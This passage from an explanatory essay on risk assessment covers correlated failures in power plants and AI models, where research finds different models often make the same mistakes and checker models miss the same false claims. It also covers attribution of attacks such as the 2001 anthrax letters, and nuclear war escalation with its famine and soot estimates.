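| 6,000 or more | 0.06% | 0.1%, always a million |

The standard deviation, a measure of how far yearly tolls typically differ from the average, is about 1,000 deaths for the independent accidents and about 31,600 for the shared fault.

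Safety records can be very misleading about the shared fault. Over 50 years, the independent accidents would kill about 50,000 people, so the danger would be obvious. The shared fault would have a 95 percent chance of killing nobody in that time, so the plants would probably have a perfect record.

An insurer that paid $1 million per death would pay out $1 billion in an average year for the independent accidents. With that much in premiums and another $4 billion in reserve, it could cover five accidents in one year, and there would be more than five in only about one year in 1,700. It would need $1 trillion to cover the shared fault. If investors want a 5 percent annual return on the reserve, the insurer has to charge about $1.2 billion a year for the independent accidents and $51 billion for the shared fault.

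Real insurers have refused to cover much smaller losses. In 1957 American insurers would cover only $60 million of the damage from a reactor accident, so Congress had the government cover up to $500 million more and capped the industry's liability at $560 million.

Correlated failures also leave emergency services with less outside help. If one town's plant fails, the other 999 towns can each send an ambulance, but if all 1,000 plants fail on the same day, each town has only its own ambulances.

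Most real systems fall between the two extremes. Reactor engineers often deal with common-cause failure, which Rasmussen's team had trouble quantifying, by assuming that some fraction of each part's failures come from causes that disable all the similar parts together. The same method works for the plants:

| Share of each plant's risk from the shared fault | Expected deaths per year | Standard deviation | Yearly chance of a million deaths |
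|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | practically none |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3,300 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even if only 1 percent of the risk comes from the shared fault, the standard deviation more than triples, while the expected deaths do not change.

### Whether different AI models fail together

If the plants' software were an AI model, buying models from several companies would help only if those models made different mistakes. Researchers have recently begun to measure whether they do.

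*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked at random. On another set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

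The same researchers simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. Applicants get five interviews on average, however the firms choose. If the firms chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none. As with the plants, the average stays the same and correlation determines who bears the loss.

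Models' forecasts also go wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to scale. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions. A standard formula converts correlated forecasts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

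equivalent independent forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For three AI models at 0.77, the answer is about 1.2. For three people at 0.2, it is about 2.1.

A less worrying result comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They studied what happens when one AI model checks another, using 15 models that anyone can download. The danger is that both accept the same false claim, so that nobody notices the error. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

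chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted, which was 9.8 percent for same-family pairs and 8.9 percent for mixed pairs. With a second way of reading the models' judgments, the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. Gorbett and colleagues concluded that people who choose a checker by its family are choosing on the weaker of the two terms.

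That conclusion holds for models that are often wrong. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, independent errors would lead both to accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time, and a correlation of 0.3 adds another 4.8 percentage points. If each model fails only 1 time in 1,000, independent errors would coincide 1 time in a million, but a correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 1 in 3,300, or 300 times as often. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays at 0.3 when errors are that rare. If it does, correlation increases joint failures by the largest factor in the most reliable systems.

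These experiments measured wrong answers rather than accidents. Kim and colleagues' main figure also covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so shared mistakes could become less common overall even as the models agree more often when both are wrong. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that models from different companies fail independently, but it doesn't give regulators a number they could use for chemical plants.

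### An attack without a known attacker

Enemark's example of a threat of retaliation with no known target was the seven-year search for a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters. The letters went to American news organizations and two senators, and 22 people fell ill, of whom five died. The letters praised Allah and threatened the United States, and some officials and journalists suspected Iraq.

The FBI's investigation eventually led to an American government laboratory. The bureau concluded in 2008 that the Army microbiologist Bruce Ivins had sent the letters (CIDRAP, 2011). He had killed himself that July as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Investigators had earlier focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whose lawsuit the government settled in 2008 for about $5.8 million. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, finding that Ivins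 had acted alone.

The investigative summary on the 2001 anthrax mailings, quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal (2010), attributes the investigation's delay partly to the scientific methods available at the start. Researchers had to develop new ones to trace the spores to a particular flask. A National Research Council committee then reviewed that work. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the committee found the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not contradict the FBI's conclusion. The Associated Press (2011) quotes a university president describing the evidence as "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

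A nuclear explosion would give investigators more evidence. In nuclear forensics, scientists measure the radioactive material left behind to infer what kind of bomb it was and where its fuel came from. American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, and President Truman announced the test 25 days after it happened. Attribution was easy in that case because there was only one plausible suspect.

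A smuggled bomb could be much harder to trace. In 1999 Bulgarian border guards found a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a car. American scientists studied it for months and learned a good deal about how it was made, but they could not identify the source. Even a perfect match would identify only the country that made the uranium, and thieves might have stolen it from there.

Computer attackers can forge evidence of who was responsible. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malicious software knocked out the Games' website and wireless network. Parts of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but security researchers soon found that the resemblance had been planted. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. If the attack had killed people, South Korea might have had to decide on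 a response while the evidence still pointed to the wrong country.

How easily an attacker can be identified affects how likely an attack is. Suppose a leader values the gains from an attack at 10 and the losses from retaliation at 100. The expected gains exceed the expected losses only if the chance of identification and punishment is below 10 percent. A missile has a visible launch site, so the chance is close to 100 percent. If a disease outbreak could pass for a natural one, the chance might be 5 percent. Even if the missile and the outbreak would each kill 10,000 people, this leader would start only the outbreak.

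Uncertainty about who carried out an attack changes what the victim can do afterward. If an attack kills 10,000 people, and the victim's government is 80 percent sure who was responsible, then a retaliation that would kill 50,000 has a 20 percent chance of hitting a country that did nothing. The expected number of deaths there is 10,000, as many as the attack killed.

The difficulty of identifying attackers can be overstated. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reported in 2013 that governments had traced about three-quarters of terrorist attacks that killed 100 or more people, and that deadlier attacks were more likely to be traced. A government that wants to extract concessions also has to reveal that it was responsible. The problem is worst with attackers who make no demands and have no country to retaliate against, such as Ivins, if the FBI was right about him. Antibiotics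 and early warning save lives whoever the attacker is, so a government that doubts it could identify an attacker has a reason to spend more on protection and rely less on threats.

### What might follow a single bomb

The Office of Technology Assessment's tables give the deaths from one nuclear bomb but leave out any retaliation. Suppose that a 15-kiloton bomb kills 100,000 people and might set off a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 such bombs. The first row of the next table gives 27 million direct deaths for that war. A 1 in 270 chance of escalation would therefore add as many expected deaths as the bomb itself causes, and a 1 in 10 chance would add 27 times as many.

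In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries researchers estimated how many more people would starve after a nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight, shortening or ruining growing seasons around the world for about a decade.

| Bombs used on cities | Energy of each | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | Without food by end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
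| 100 | 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last row describes a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, and the others describe wars between India and Pakistan. In every row, famine kills between 9 and 18 times as many people as the bombs do, and most of the deaths would occur in countries that took no part in the war.

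The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, feed half of their livestock grain to people, and give just enough food to as many people as possible and none to the rest. The researchers calculated that if countries instead shared food equally, wasted none of it and fed all the livestock grain to people, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Famine deaths from the same war could therefore range from almost none to 2.5 billion, depending on these assumptions.

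Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a 2026 overview by a researcher who studies how to feed people after disasters, cites later work suggesting that cooperation and new food sources could prevent most or all of the famine deaths. It also cites evidence that even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt trade. The low figure depends on governments cooperating unusually well just after a nuclear war, so it seems less likely than the high one.

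The death count also depends on the period it covers. Soot from a nuclear war would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, with effects lasting a century.

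### The dispute over soot

The famine estimates depend on soot rising above the weather, because rain soon washes out anything lower. At Los Alamos, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues simulated the war in the first row of the table (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). They estimated that the fires would produce 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million other researchers had assumed, but that nearly all of it would stay below about 12 kilometers. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

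When the Los Alamos team started its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already at 9 to 13 kilometers, it found cooling similar to that in earlier studies. The two sides therefore mostly agree about how the climate would respond and disagree about the fires and smoke. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups' work, reaches the same conclusion.

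Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues objected that the simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, ended too soon, and left out the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses, which helps smoke rise. In its *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team defended its choices on the first three points and agreed that the fourth needed more research. The team also conceded that its simulated fire never became a firestorm, a fire strong enough to draw in air from all around, but argued that firestorms were unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete.

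Other atmospheric scientists have since simulated firestorms in the same atmospheric conditions. The smoke reached the stratosphere, where soot can stay for years, only when the simulations included moisture. This weakens the Los Alamos result if firestorms form, but it doesn't show that they would. That depends on how much of a modern city would burn, and published estimates imply anything from no nuclear winter to a certain one, according to Existential Crunch.

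Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that skeptics of nuclear winter mostly work at laboratories that design nuclear weapons and argues that their institutions benefit from playing down the danger. He adds that the scientists who warned of nuclear winter were not politically neutral either. The laboratories' interests are a good reason to ask for their data and code, but not evidence about how high smoke rises. Existential Crunch describes the data and code as hard for outsiders to get.

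*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by Congress, did no modeling of its own and left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its assignment. It concluded that uncertainty grows with each step from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. The 5.3 billion figure assumes 4,400 bombs, more than twice as many as the largest of these scenarios. The review committee thought a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it.

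The committee's main recommendation was that several groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. The United Nations has appointed its own scientific panel, which is due to report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

### Charts that credit the bomb with saving lives

Some strategists argue that the risk of escalation should lower the death count, because fear of nuclear war has kept the great powers from fighting one another. Since the 1990s, American defense officials have supported this argument with charts in which the share of the world's people killed in war drops sharply after 1945. One appeared in the Defense Department's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review.

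In *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era*, Ice, Scouras and Toton (2022) could not reproduce the original chart or the 2018 version from their stated sources. They also found a basic flaw in the design. Each bar shows a period's total war deaths divided by a single figure for world population, but the bars cover 100 years each before 1900 and much shorter periods after it. If war killed 0.02 percent of people every year, a 100-year bar would show 2 percent and a 10-year bar only 0.2 percent.

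On a year-by-year chart, war deaths since 1945 look much lower than in the first half of the twentieth century, but similar to those in many long stretches before the First World War. Ice and colleagues do not conclude that nuclear weapons failed to prevent wars. Nobody knows how many people would have died in war without nuclear weapons, so a chart of actual deaths cannot show whether they prevented wars.

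Even if nuclear weapons prevent wars, the lives they save must be weighed against the lives lost in a war they might cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of the largest war in the famine table, which would kill about 5.7 billion people in all. That is 5.7 million expected deaths a year, so the weapons would have to prevent a war as deadly as the Second World War about every 14 years to offset them. At those odds, there would be a 92 percent chance of getting through 80 years without the larger war, so nuclear weapons, like the plants with the shared fault, could have a good record and still be extremely dangerous.

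The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, considers both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain.

### What a model can include

Death counts are still useful even though they leave out so much. The 27 million and the 255 million for a war between India and Pakistan are uncertain, but without counts like these nobody could show how much a single-bomb toll omits.

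Correlation is the easiest omission to fix. An analyst needs only one more number, the share of the risk that comes from a common cause, to publish a frequency curve instead of an average. Even a rough guess at that number is far better than leaving it out. Raising the plants' share from zero to 1 percent more than triples the standard deviation, while raising it from 5 to 10 percent increases the standard deviation by only about 40 percent. For AI, a regulator could start by asking hospitals, banks and power companies which models they use.

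Escalation can be only partly modelled. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. An analyst could use work like this to add branches to an event tree like those Rasmussen's team drew for reactors. But engineers can estimate how often pumps fail from long records of failures, and the probability of escalation can't be estimated that way because no two nuclear-armed countries have ever fought a nuclear war.

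The results can therefore vary enormously. For the 15-kiloton bomb that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 370,000 if the chance of a 100-bomb war is 1 percent and nobody starves. It is about 56 million if the chance is 20 percent and the famine estimate is right. A decision-maker would learn more from separate figures than from an average of these two totals: 100,000 deaths from the bomb, 27 million more if the war follows, and up to 255 million more if the soot rises and trade stops.

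Risk assessments should discuss attribution in words alongside the casualty estimate. Attribution doesn't change how many people an attack kills, and any probability of identifying the attacker would depend on who the attacker was and how hard they tried to hide. A hospital planner deciding how many antibiotics to store can ignore it. But for an official considering retaliation for the anthrax letters in late 2001, the five deaths mattered far less than the fact that nobody could yet say whether the sender was a foreign government, a terrorist group or an American scientist.
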